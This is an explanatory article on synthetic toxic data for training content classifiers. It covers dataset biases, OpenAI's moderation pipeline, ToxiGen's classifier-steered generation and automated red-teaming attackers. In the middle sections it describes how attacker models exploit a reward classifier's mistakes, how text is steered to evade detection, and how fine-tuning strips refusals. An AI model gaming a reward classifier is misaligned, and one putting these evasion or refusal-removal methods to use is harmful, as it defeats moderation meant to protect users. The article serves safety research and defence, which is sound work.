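# Making toxic data to train content classifiers: the evidence and the ethics

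## Why make toxic text to train a content classifier?

A content classifier is a model that scores how likely a text is to belong to a banned category, such as hate speech, threats or encouragement of self-harm. Social networks, newspapers with comment sections and chatbot companies use classifiers to decide which messages to block and which to send to a human moderator. Developers train classifiers on examples, which have to include banned material. Most examples come from real posts and messages. Others are synthetic, which means that people write them for training or a language model generates them.

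Toxic text is hateful, abusive or harassing language. Hate speech is toxic text that attacks people for a group characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation. Some toxic text contains no slurs or swearwords, such as a demeaning stereotype expressed politely. Researchers call this implicit toxicity. It is hard for classifiers to detect, which is one of the main reasons developers began creating examples.

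### How a classifier turns examples into decisions

Training starts with a set of texts, each labelled 1 if it belongs to the banned category and 0 if it does not. Human annotators usually assign the labels by following written guidelines. The developer runs the texts in batches through a neural network, almost always one that has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text. The network computes a score *p* between 0 and 1 for each text, and a loss function measures how far the score is from the label *y*. The usual loss function is −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)], which is close to zero when the score is close to the label and grows without limit as the score approaches the wrong label. An optimisation procedure adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole set. The network never receives a definition of hate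 speech, so it relies on whatever features happened to separate the ones from the zeros in that set.

The labels are also matters of judgement, and a classifier reproduces the standard of whoever labelled its examples. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that LGBTQ+ respondents, young adults and people who had suffered harassment were more likely than others to call a random online comment toxic.

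A classifier gives each text a score, and the website's operator chooses a threshold and decides what happens to texts above it. Perspective API, a free Google service that scores comments for toxicity, has been among the most widely used classifiers. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day. The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* page describes a commenting system that used Perspective with a default threshold of 0.8. If a comment scored above that, the system warned the commenter and let them rewrite it. If the new version still scored too high, it went to a moderator instead of appearing on the page. Other operators delete texts above the threshold automatically, or have a human review only those that score near it.

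Two kinds of error follow from any threshold. A false positive is harmless text that the classifier flags, and a false negative is toxic text that it lets through. Several measures count these errors in different ways:

- Recall is the share of toxic texts that the classifier catches.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are correct.
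- F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so that it is low when either one is low.

All four change with the threshold. Raising it either lowers recall or leaves it unchanged, as Google's machine-learning course explains, while precision often rises. AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and it equals the chance that a random toxic text scores above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ordering. Average precision, also called AUPRC, is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Unlike AUC, it depends on how rare the toxic texts are.

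A classifier can have a good AUC and still make poor decisions. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services in 2024 with more than five million queries. On a set of mostly implicit statements about minorities, Perspective API had an AUC of 0.83, so it ranked the texts fairly well. It still missed 75% of the hateful ones because their scores fell below the auditors' threshold.

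### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a site receives 100,000 posts, of which 1% are toxic, and its classifier has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. The classifier catches 900 of the 1,000 toxic posts, but it also wrongly flags 4,950 of the 99,000 harmless ones.

| | Toxic | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Let through | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

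Precision is 900 out of 5,850, or about 15%, and F1 is about 0.26. On a test set in which half the texts were toxic, the same classifier would have a precision of about 95% and an F1 of 0.92. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is even less informative here. It is about 95%, but a program that never flagged anything would reach 99%.

The false positive rate therefore matters a lot when toxic text is rare. Cutting it from 5% to 1% would leave 990 wrong flags and raise precision to about 48%. To do that without losing recall, the classifier must separate toxic posts from harmless ones that resemble them, so the developer needs examples of both.

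Tests on real posts confirm this arithmetic. For *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), annotators labelled 240,000 tweets taken at random from a single day in September 2022, 20,000 for each of eight languages and four countries. On average, 0.7% were hateful. The publicly available models tested had an average precision of 9.4% on these tweets, against 40% on the datasets that academics normally use and 87% on a suite of short test cases. Offensive but not hateful posts were far more common than hateful ones, and the models ranked many of them near the top. To catch more than 80% of the hate with these models, moderators would have had to read at least a tenth of all tweets. Some samples contained very few hateful tweets (31 for Kenya), so the figures for single countries are rough. Platforms may have had better private models, but a better model only lowers the error rates and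 does not change the base rate.

### What collected data lacks

The same rarity makes training examples hard to find. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in a sample of user prompts to OpenAI's models, 0.04% contained self-harm and 0.017% contained threatening hate. At that rate, a team labelling random prompts would have to read nearly six million to find 1,000 examples of threatening hate.

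So researchers look where abuse is likely. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, examined 63 public datasets and found that on average 36.7% of their content was abusive, compared with probably less than 1% of what people post. The most common shortcut is to search for offensive words, but this skews the sample. According to *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022), text search lowers the share of offensive posts that are really abusive, because abuse depends less on particular words than rudeness does. If researchers search only for known hate words, their dataset will contain no hate speech without those words. Adding a random sample may not help much. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) examined one well-known dataset that combined keyword search with random sampling, and found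 only about ten hateful posts without a known hate word for every hundred with one.

Searching can also turn up text from the same few people. Vidgen and Derczynski report that in one heavily cited Twitter dataset, two accounts wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and one account wrote 99% of the racist ones. A classifier can do well on such data by learning one person's phrasing. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) reduced biases of this kind, and scores on popular datasets dropped sharply from those reported in earlier work. The drop was largest on datasets with more implicit abuse.

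Datasets of real posts also decay. Several widely used ones contain only labels and post IDs, so each new researcher must download the text again, and by then platforms or users may have deleted it. Vidgen and Derczynski cite an estimate that one dataset lost more than 60% of its content within about twelve months. Abusive posts disappear faster than harmless ones, and blatant abuse probably disappears fastest, so the mix of remaining posts also changes. Researchers can share synthetic text directly, since no platform's terms of service prevent it.

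Existing datasets also cover languages and targeted groups unevenly. English appeared in 25 of the 63 datasets, while Russian and Farsi appeared in none. For two-thirds of the languages and countries, hate aimed at people for their politics was much more common in the HateDay sample than in academic datasets. Tonneau and colleagues found that detection worked better where the targets in existing datasets matched the targets of real hate (a correlation of 0.76), but the number of labelled examples was not significantly related to performance. With only twelve samples, this evidence is suggestive at most, but it favours writing examples to fill particular gaps over collecting more of the same.

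### Harmless mentions flagged, polite hate missed

These defects cause two errors that users notice. Classifiers flag harmless sentences that mention a minority and pass hateful sentences that are politely worded.

The false alarms arise because people who write abuse online often name minorities, so the name of a group can become a good predictor of the label in a collected dataset. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) point out in *TOXIGEN*, a machine-written dataset meant to correct such imbalances, that over 93% of mentions of Jewish people in one collected dataset were toxic. A classifier that treats the name itself as evidence of hate will be right most of the time on that data. Markov and colleagues traced one such error to their training set, where 17 of the 21 examples containing "all immigrants" were undesirable, and their classifier could score the phrase alone as hate. Earlier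 versions also confidently classified the words "black women" as hateful.

Commercial products had the same weakness. In the 2024 audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Google's text moderation service labelled 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people as toxic, although half of the 400 were harmless. All five services in the audit also tended to flag counter-speech, replies that challenge hate and often quote it.

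Dialect can have the same effect as a group's name. For *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets, and every one predicted abuse at substantially higher rates in African American English than in Standard American English. Some of this bias comes from the labels. In another 2019 experiment, summarised in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026), annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew its likely dialect. Annotators' own views also matter, although *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found only a weak correlation, about 0.09, between an annotator's score on a scale of racist beliefs and their rating of posts in African American English as racist. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity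 and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) found that heavy use of African American English expressions still raised toxicity scores, in transcribed speech as well as in online posts, even when the speakers were discussing nearly the same subject.

Classifiers miss implicit toxicity for the converse reason. If nearly every toxic example in the training set contains an offensive word, a classifier learns to treat the absence of such words as a sign that text is harmless. *HateCheck* (2020), a suite of 29 functional tests, checks for both errors with 18 kinds of hateful statement and 11 kinds of harmless statement that resemble them. The four models in the original study handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, but they correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that this is because benign training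 text often contains ordinary swearing but not slurs that members of a group use affectionately among themselves.

Moving the threshold cannot fix this, because a higher threshold frees more harmless speech but lets more abuse through, and a lower one does the opposite. The classifier has to get better at ranking hateful texts above harmless ones, so its training data must break the link between a text's wording and its label. That takes many harmless sentences about minorities and many hateful sentences without hateful words, and collected data contains few of either.

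Newer systems have reduced the problem but not removed it. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, including two current multilingual guard models (classifiers that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs), in eleven languages. They measured whether each system could rank harmful statements above harmless look-alikes as reliably as an individual native speaker tells them apart. The systems fell short in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages, but performance in Arabic and romanised Hindi stayed near chance.

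### OpenAI's moderation system of 2022

The system that Markov and colleagues built is an early, well-documented example of combining collected and manufactured data. OpenAI wanted a classifier for five broad categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and three severe subcategories. The team could find hardly any public examples for some of these, so it had GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, write the initial ones from templates that varied details such as the narrator and the type of text. The team could then use these examples to train its annotators and a first classifier.

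The team then used the classifier to find better data. In each round they ran it over real user traffic and sent three kinds of text for labelling: a random sample, texts that scored high, and texts the classifier was most uncertain about. This procedure, called active learning, found undesirable content at least ten times as often as random sampling did in every category. Where examples were still scarce, the team had the language model write similar ones, which annotators then labelled.

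Another synthetic set addressed false alarms. The team took sentence templates that the classifier tended to label hateful and filled the subject slot with either a demographic group or an object such as a blanket. The same unflattering adjective appeared in both hateful and harmless sentences, so neither the adjective nor a colour word was enough to predict the label. Employees also red-teamed the classifier before each release, trying by hand to make it fail. They found, among other things, that a hash sign raised the hate score, probably because so many of the hateful training examples were tweets. The team wrote and generated new examples to correct such errors.

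An experiment with three training sets gives some idea of what each source contributed. The figures are average precision on real user traffic.

| Category | Public data (about 90,000 examples) | With 69,000 synthetic examples added | With 60,000 labelled user samples added as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

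Synthetic examples clearly improved the classifier's score for hate and barely improved it for self-harm, while the score for graphic violence fell. Real samples made a far larger difference. The comparison somewhat favours real samples because the test texts came from the same traffic, but that was also the traffic the classifier had to moderate. When Markov and colleagues added twice as much synthetic text as they had labelled data, and labelled it on the assumption that the generator had followed its instructions, performance got worse. In this system, synthetic data was useful for getting started and for fixing specific faults.

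### Three uses, with different risks

Developers use manufactured toxic text to train classifiers, attacker models, and general language models. These uses differ mainly in what the finished model can output.

A typical classifier outputs a number. OpenAI's was originally a GPT model, but the developers replaced the final layer, which chooses each word, with eight small networks that each score one category. After that change the model could not write an insult, however many it had processed in training. It could still give wrong scores, which silence people or leave them unprotected. Some danger also remains because the dataset and the generator that wrote it still exist, and somebody can use a classifier's scores to steer a generator towards text that evades detection. Some guard models are language models that write their verdicts in words, and because they keep the layer that produces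 text, they don't have the same safeguard.

Developers train or prompt an attacker model to find inputs on which another model fails, so that they can fix the failures. The attacker model itself outputs harmful material. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, trains an attacker by trial and error with automatic rewards. Better training also makes a stolen copy of the attacker more dangerous.

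A developer might include toxic examples when training a general language model that will talk to the public, for instance so that it can recognise abuse or refuse requests for it. The model keeps its full ability to write, so it may learn to imitate the examples as well as recognise them.

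## How is toxic training data made?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability based on the text so far, and a sampling procedure picks one. A developer who wants toxic text can change the prompt, fine-tune the model to shift its probabilities, or alter the sampling procedure. People also write examples by hand, often while trying to fool a classifier, but a model can produce hundreds of thousands. At that scale nobody reads most of the texts, so the label usually reflects what the developer asked for, which may differ from what the model wrote.

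### Prompting with example sentences

Hartvigsen and colleagues made ToxiGen with GPT-3, which in 2022 readily produced biased and toxic text. They used demonstration-based prompting, in which the prompt lists sentences of the desired kind and the model adds another.

The researchers first had to find example sentences. They took harmless ones from blog posts and news articles that mention a minority group, and toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit, where they looked for hostility expressed without slurs. Neither source supplied enough, so they gave GPT-3 the few sentences they had, read through many of its continuations, added the best to the list and repeated the process. They ended up with 20 to 50 sentences per group. Each of the 13 groups had one toxic set and one harmless set, making 26 sets in all.

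For each statement, a program drew five sentences at random from one set and listed them with an empty item at the end. GPT-3 filled in that item, and the program stopped it at the end of the line. A small set of examples can give a lot of variety, because 20 sentences allow 15,504 different draws and 50 allow more than two million. Most of the dataset comes from top-k sampling, which picks each token at random from the *k* most probable ones.

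The result was 274,186 statements, split almost evenly between toxic and benign for every group. This balance prevents the name of a group from predicting the label, a problem in much collected data. A check against a list of offensive words found no profanity or slurs in 98.2% of the statements.

Each statement took the label of its prompt. To test this method, the team had three annotators rate each of 792 statements for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and counted scores above 3 as toxic. All three agreed on the category in 55% of cases, and at least two agreed in 93%. A majority thought a human had written the text in 90.5% of cases. The annotators also rated statements about equally harmful whether they imagined the author as a person or an AI system. The writing was therefore realistic enough to stand in for human posts, at least in single sentences. However, about a fifth of the statements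 did not mention the group in the prompt.

### One generator for each label

Fine-tuning trains the model on the examples instead of putting them in the prompt. In *Towards Hate Speech Detection at Large via Deep Generative Modeling*, Wullach, Adler and Minkov (2020) began with five datasets of collected texts labelled as hate or non-hate. For each dataset, they fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor, on the hateful texts and another on the non-hateful ones. Each of the ten resulting models generated 600,000 short texts without a prompt, so the fine-tuning alone determined their subject and tone.

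Not everything a hate generator writes is hateful, so the team filtered the output. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model suited to classification, on the same labelled data and used it to score the generated texts. They kept the 100,000 texts from each generator that best matched the intended label, for a corpus of a million. In a follow-up, *Fight Fire with Fire* (2021), they instead kept every generated hate text that the classifier scored at least 0.7, which discarded about two thirds of them. Later work has often used the same generate-then-filter procedure. *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024), for example, keeps a text only if the classifier's label matches the generator's.

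The filter learned from the same collected data whose gaps the synthetic text is meant to fill. If the classifier misses polite hate, it will score a polite hateful sentence as harmless, and the filter will discard that sentence. The surviving texts are mostly ones that a classifier of this kind can already recognise, but they can still be useful because their vocabulary is more varied. Wullach and colleagues found many hateful terms in the generated tweets that were absent from the originals, and thought this lexical variety was their method's main contribution. They did not expect it to help much with sarcasm or implicit hate.

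A newer system uses people to define the labels and a classifier to look for difficult examples. Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *BingoGuard*, wanted a guard model that could grade how harmful a chatbot's answer is, on a scale from 0 (safe) to 4. They therefore needed harmful answers at four controlled levels of severity, which existing datasets did not supply. They worked in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned an open chat model on harmful answers from existing data until it stopped refusing, and collected its answers to 18,109 unsafe requests.
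2. Other chat models rewrote each answer at all four levels. Human annotators checked the rewrites against written criteria and kept between 273 and 502 for each level.
3. The team fine-tuned separate generators on the approved answers for each level. A new answer's severity label came from the generator that wrote it, with no further human labelling.

Yin and colleagues then trained a weak first version of the guard model, ran it and some public guard models on the candidate answers, and looked for harmful answers that the weak model missed. They replaced easier answers in the training set with these, and could repeat the cycle. Unlike the GPT-2 work, which discarded texts that a classifier got wrong, this method keeps them. It could do so because people had approved the examples that defined each level. The training labels still depend on the generators, and the experts reviewed every answer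 only in the separate test set of 988.

The same dataset includes harmless requests that GPT-4o wrote using alarming words, such as a question about killing a computer process. A guard model needs these for the same reason a hate speech classifier needs harmless sentences about minorities.

### Steering each word with a classifier

Demonstration prompts give no guarantee that the output will be hard to classify. Hartvigsen and colleagues therefore built a second method, ALICE, which consults a toxicity classifier while the sentence is still being written. It chooses the next token by a combined score:

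score = λ_L log *p*(language model) + λ_C log *p*(classifier)

The first is the language model's probability for that token, given the text so far. The second is the classifier's probability that the sentence, with the token added, belongs to a chosen class. The weights λ_L and λ_C set how much each probability counts, and the team used 0.5 for both.

ALICE combines a toxic prompt with the classifier's probability of "benign" to find toxic text that the classifier misses. It can also combine a benign prompt with the probability of "toxic" to find harmless text that the classifier flags.

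Suppose the prompt is toxic and there are two candidates for the next word. Using natural logarithms:

| | Language model | Classifier ("benign") | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.5 × (−0.92) + 0.5 × (−2.30) ≈ −1.61 |
| Word B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.5 × (−1.61) + 0.5 × (−0.51) ≈ −1.06 |

According to the language model alone, A is twice as likely as B. ALICE ranks B higher because the classifier gives it a much higher probability of being harmless. With equal weights, the ranking is the same as multiplying the two probabilities, which gives 0.04 for A and 0.12 for B. A word to which either model assigns a probability near zero will therefore almost always rank below the alternatives, which keeps the sentence readable.

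ALICE used beam search, which extends several partial sentences at once and keeps the best ones, in this case ten, because a word that looks good at first can lead to a poor sentence. The classifier was a version of HateBERT, a BERT model further trained on text from banned Reddit communities. To prevent copying, ALICE also barred most words that appeared in the prompt. It was slower and more restricted than ordinary sampling, and contributed only 14,174 of ToxiGen's statements.

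### How often the labels are wrong

The formula rewards a sentence equally for raising the classifier's probability of "benign" in either of two ways. The sentence can stay hateful but avoid the features the classifier relies on, which is what the developers want, or it can stop being hateful.

Hartvigsen and colleagues tested this with 125 prompts, 62 of them toxic. For each prompt, they generated one statement with ALICE and one with top-k sampling, and annotators judged both. Of the statements generated from toxic prompts, 67.7% were toxic with top-k sampling and 40.3% with ALICE. With ALICE's steering, most of these statements were therefore harmless or ambiguous, but would still have been labeled toxic.

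A larger check by the same team gave the opposite ranking. Annotators judged 8,960 statements drawn at random from the training data, about half from each method. They rated 66.9% of ALICE's toxic-labelled statements as toxic, against 57.9% for ordinary sampling. The smaller test compares the two methods more fairly because it used the same prompts for both, but it had only 62 toxic prompts. The larger check is a better guide to the dataset that people train on. The table also includes the million-text corpus from GPT-2, from which Wullach and colleagues read a sample of 1,000 texts themselves.

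| Method | Toxic labels that readers confirmed | Harmless labels that readers confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen, ordinary sampling (same prompts) | 67.7% | 95.2% |
| ToxiGen, ALICE (same prompts) | 40.3% | 92.1% |
| ToxiGen, ordinary sampling (random sample) | 57.9% | 90.0% |
| ToxiGen, ALICE (random sample) | 66.9% | 93.2% |
| GPT-2 generators with a BERT filter | 65% | 86% |

In every row, the harmless labels are much more reliable than the toxic ones. Ordinary sampling produced about 95% of ToxiGen, so if the random sample is representative, roughly two in five of its toxic labels are on text that readers would not call toxic. Even after filtering, a third of the remaining GPT-2 "hate" did not read as hate to its own developers.

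When a harmless sentence about a minority is wrongly labelled 1 (toxic), training raises the classifier's score for that sentence and makes it more prone to the false alarms that ToxiGen was meant to reduce. OpenAI's team had encountered a similar problem with its moderation system. As a partial remedy, Hartvigsen and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier on the 8,960 human judgements, used it to score all of ToxiGen, and published the scores alongside the original labels so that users could choose between them.

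Human annotators can miss toxic content too. One message thanked an online movement for its support, and the annotators rated it as harmless, probably because they did not know the movement was misogynistic.

ALICE did succeed at its main task. Among the statements in the larger sample that annotators considered toxic, HateBERT misclassified 59% of ALICE's, compared with 27% of those from ordinary sampling. But ALICE had steered against HateBERT, so this does not show that other classifiers would misclassify the text as often.

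### Training a model to attack another

ALICE has to run a new search for every sentence, whereas an attacker model learns from its successes and, once trained, can produce new attacks with little computation. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the basic setup, used at DeepMind. An attacker writes a question, the target chatbot answers it, and a classifier scores the answer for offensiveness. The target was a chatbot based on Gopher, DeepMind's largest language model at the time. The attacker was also Gopher, and the classifier was a smaller version fine-tuned on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots.

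They compared four ways of getting questions from the attacker:

- In zero-shot generation, the attacker simply continued a list of questions to ask someone. Of half a million questions, 3.7% drew an offensive reply, which gave 18,444 failures to learn from.
- In few-shot generation, the prompt also contained five earlier questions. The chance of choosing a question was proportional to e^(*r*/0.1), where *r* was the classifier's score for the reply it had drawn. A question with a score of 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to appear as one with a score of 0.1.
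- In supervised learning, they fine-tuned the attacker on the zero-shot questions that had worked.
- In reinforcement learning, the attacker wrote questions, received a numerical reward for each and adjusted its weights to make highly rewarded questions more likely.

The attacker's reward was −log(1 − *r*), where *r* is the classifier's score for how offensive the reply is. The reward is about 0.7 when *r* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *r* is 0.99, so the attacker gained most from replies that the classifier scored as clearly offensive. If the attacker's output had no question mark, the reward was −3. The strongest attacker trained this way drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time.

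Most of the questions were not offensive themselves. The classifier flagged 2.3% of the zero-shot questions and at most 19% of those from reinforcement learning, compared with 36% of the questions that paid human attackers wrote. The questions are therefore useful as examples of innocent-looking inputs that lead to toxic text, which the chatbot's replies supply. A guard model that checks both sides of a conversation needs training on both the questions and the replies.

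The reward depends on the classifier's verdict, so an attacker will exploit the classifier's mistakes if that is easier than causing real failures. This happened in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which trained an attacker to draw false statements from GPT-3. With a classifier trained on an existing set of true and false claims, the attacker settled on toxic nonsense that the classifier reliably scored as false. The results were more sensible with a classifier trained on 20,000 of GPT-3's own statements, which people had labelled as true, false or neither.

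### Why attackers repeat themselves

In Perez and colleagues' study, 78% of the most successful attacker's questions contained the word "invisible", mostly in variations on what someone would do if nobody could see them. A dataset of such questions would give a classifier many examples of the same weakness.

The cause is the objective, which gives the same reward for finding a fault again as for finding it the first time. Suppose an attacker knows two attacks, A with a 60% chance of success and B with 50%, and uses A with probability *p* and B otherwise. Its expected reward is 0.6*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), or 0.5 + 0.1*p*, which is highest when *p* is 1. The attacker therefore does best by never using B, even though B would reveal a different fault.

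Perez and colleagues countered this by penalizing the attacker's KL divergence from its starting model, a measure of how far its probabilities have moved. With a penalty of weight β, the best strategy uses each attack in proportion to its original probability multiplied by e^(reward/β). In the example, an attacker that starts by using A and B equally ends up using A about 73% of the time if β is 0.1, and more than 99% if β is 0.02. The DeepMind results followed this pattern. The attacker that kept returning to invisibility had the weakest of the three penalties they tried, and the one with the strongest penalty generated questions about as varied and as effective as those of paid human attackers.

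A diversity term rewards variety directly, whereas a KL penalty can only preserve variety that the starting model already had. Casper and colleagues used a diversity term when they trained a small model, the attacker, to write prompts that draw toxic text from GPT-2-xl, the target. They first sampled 80,000 sentences from the target and labelled them with an existing toxicity classifier, which stood in for human judges. Fewer than 1% were toxic. They trained five new classifiers on these labels, then rewarded the attacker more when the new classifiers were more confident that the target's output was toxic and when the prompts in a batch were farther apart. They measured distance by the angles between the prompts' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their content inside the target model.

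With both terms, 31% of the target's outputs were toxic on average over two runs. Without the diversity term, the attacker produced prompts made almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of the outputs were toxic. An attacker can therefore collapse onto a pattern that doesn't work. Even with the diversity term, the attacker was not very fluent, and many of its prompts repeated words and phrases in ways that no ordinary user would.

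In the two-attack example, a diversity bonus can be based on the probability that two attacks drawn independently will differ, which is 2*p*(1 − *p*). If the reward includes 0.1 times that probability, the best value of *p* falls from 1 to 0.75. The attacker still favours its more successful attack, but it now uses the other a quarter of the time.

Narrowing remains a problem with current training methods. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker and a defending model against each other in three runs and rewarded the attacker only for success. Diversity, measured as the average distance between the embeddings of different attacks with the same harmful goal, had fallen to between 0.61 and 0.63 of its starting value after 24 updates in all three runs. In two of them, it first rose well above its starting level. Over the same 24 updates,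 the typical success rate in training rose from about 4% to 40%. The training included a KL penalty, but with a very small weight.

The attacker's loss of diversity does not seem to come from the defender learning to block attacks and leaving fewer that work. In a second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava froze the defender, and the attacker lost diversity even sooner. By the twelfth update, diversity was at 0.50 of its starting value, compared with 0.89 when the defender was also learning. A learning defender seems to have delayed the loss by making old attacks stop working.

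The more likely cause of the narrowing is how the training method assigns credit. The attacker writes 16 attacks for each goal, and each attack's credit in the update is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 succeed, each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Four near-copies of one trick get the same credit as four different tricks. Tava also found that attacks closest to an earlier success were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed, so narrowing toward earlier successes tended to earn more reward. The study had one run for each condition and did not test a reward for novelty, so it supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

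Adding such a reward does not always help. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), an extra diversity term sometimes produced an attacker that was both more varied and more successful on unfamiliar goals. In other runs, it made training unstable and produced very poor attackers.

### Getting toxic text from models that refuse

GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 would continue almost any text. Most chat models since then have been trained to refuse harmful requests, so the simplest methods are less dependable, though they still sometimes work. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports using models from OpenAI, among others, to build a hate speech dataset without needing sophisticated jailbreaks.

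Models differ a great deal in how often they produce valid toxic examples. *ToxiLab* (2024) gave open models prompts containing a role, a task description and a few examples, then measured what share of the outputs were valid examples of the harmful category. One of the categories, political, consisted of text targeting public figures.

| Model | Political text | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | at least 85% | at least 85% |
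| Vicuna 13B | at least 70% | at least 85% |
| Llama 2 13B | at least 85% | at most 10% |
| Llama 2 7B | at least 65% | at most 10% |
| Falcon 7B | at least 60% | at most 30% |
| Bloom 7B | at least 60% | at most 10% |
| Gemma 7B | at least 50% | refused |

These models are all old now, so the exact figures are a poor guide to their successors. They do show that how readily a model complies can depend heavily on the category, so a developer who relies on one generator may get plenty of examples for some categories and almost none for others. Even the models that complied tended to write blunt, formulaic insults. *ToxiLab* rated GPT-4's output as more varied than that of any open model it prompted.

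They then fine-tuned Mistral on harmful and harmless examples from their own collection. Fine-tuning on hate speech alone did not help. A simple classifier trained with the resulting text had an F1 of at most 0.59 on hate, compared with 0.61 for text from the unmodified model. Fine-tuning on a mixture of hate, violence and sexual content raised the F1 to 0.67 after five passes through the data, slightly above the 0.63 for GPT-4's text. Some outputs from the fine-tuned models contained strings of random characters, and some repeated one sentence several times. Occasionally a model wrote that it would like to be insulting but had to stay polite. Identical phrases also appeared in many different outputs, which suggests that the model had memorised them.

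Fine-tuning a model on harmful examples, as Yin and colleagues did in their first step, removes both its refusals and its politeness. Companies that build their own models can instead keep a helpful-only model for internal use, which has been trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. They can then describe the text they want in ordinary instructions or in a constitution, a written set of rules about what is allowed and banned.

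A model that complies with requests for toxic text may still write repetitively. *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs* (2025) compared toxic text from several current models with text that people had written. The human data contained 390 different insults, more than any model's. One model, Qwen3 32B, used a single swearword over 15,000 times, more than twice as often as the most common offensive word in the human data. A large synthetic dataset can therefore contain relatively few ways of being offensive.

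### ToxiGAN: using a language model only for harmless text

*ToxiGAN* (Li, Fillies and Paschke, 2026) avoids the refusal problem by using the large language model only to generate neutral text. Much smaller networks generate the toxic examples and steer them away from the neutral text.

ToxiGAN is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which generators and a discriminator train against each other. The generators write examples, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. There is one generator for each toxic class in a dataset, so a dataset of tweets labelled as racist, sexist or neither requires two. Each generator is an LSTM, an older and smaller type of network than those behind chatbots, and it first learns to imitate the real toxic texts in its class. The discriminator sorts texts into the toxic classes, a neutral class and a class for fakes.

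After this preparation, the generators alternate between two kinds of training step:

- In a toxicity step, the system converts a generated text into an embedding and finds the most similar neutral text in a small pool. The loss is the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Lowering it moves the generator away from neutral language.
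- In an authenticity step, the discriminator estimates the probability that the text is a real example of its class. The loss is 1 minus that probability, so a text with a probability of 0.3 has a loss of 0.7. Lowering it keeps the text realistic and in the right class.

Li and colleagues considered adding the two losses together but found that their sizes changed at different rates during training. With any fixed weighting, one loss could dominate, and the generator would either lose realism or stay too close to neutral text. Alternating between the losses avoids choosing a weighting.

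The neutral pool also changes during training. The discriminator scores real neutral texts from the dataset, and the system keeps only those the discriminator most confidently classifies as neutral, narrowing the pool to about a hundred. The system then uses these texts as examples in its prompts to the large language model, a small version of Llama 3.2, and because they are neutral, they should not trigger a refusal.

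Text can be far from neutral examples without being toxic, as a recipe or a string of nonsense could be in a gaming chat. The generators learn to produce hostile text by first imitating real toxic examples, and the discriminator keeps their output close to those examples. ToxiGAN therefore still needs some collected data for each class, and it can't easily produce a kind of abuse that nobody has labelled yet. Li and colleagues measured toxicity with an automatic scorer, which rated the output as toxic as the real data or more so. That scorer could miss the same kinds of abuse as the classifiers the data is meant to improve.

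Both additions seem to contribute. With one type of classifier, average F1 on the hate classes was 46.7% for the full system, 45.7% without the toxicity step and 44.3% without the language model's neutral text. ToxiGAN's data also did better on average than data from prompted language models, whose output Li and colleagues suspect was too polite to be useful. However, two of those models were Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters and the smallest version of GPT-4.1, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a strong model without refusals could do.

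## Do classifiers get stronger when people try to fool them?

Generators write toxic text quickly, but many of their labels are wrong, and attacker models tend to repeat one trick. Another way to get difficult examples is to have people write them while testing each one on a live classifier. The work runs in a loop:

1. People write texts that they hope the current classifier will get wrong. It scores each text at once, so they can see what works.
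2. Other people check the labels.
3. The developers add the checked texts to the training data and retrain the classifier.
4. The writers start again on the new version.

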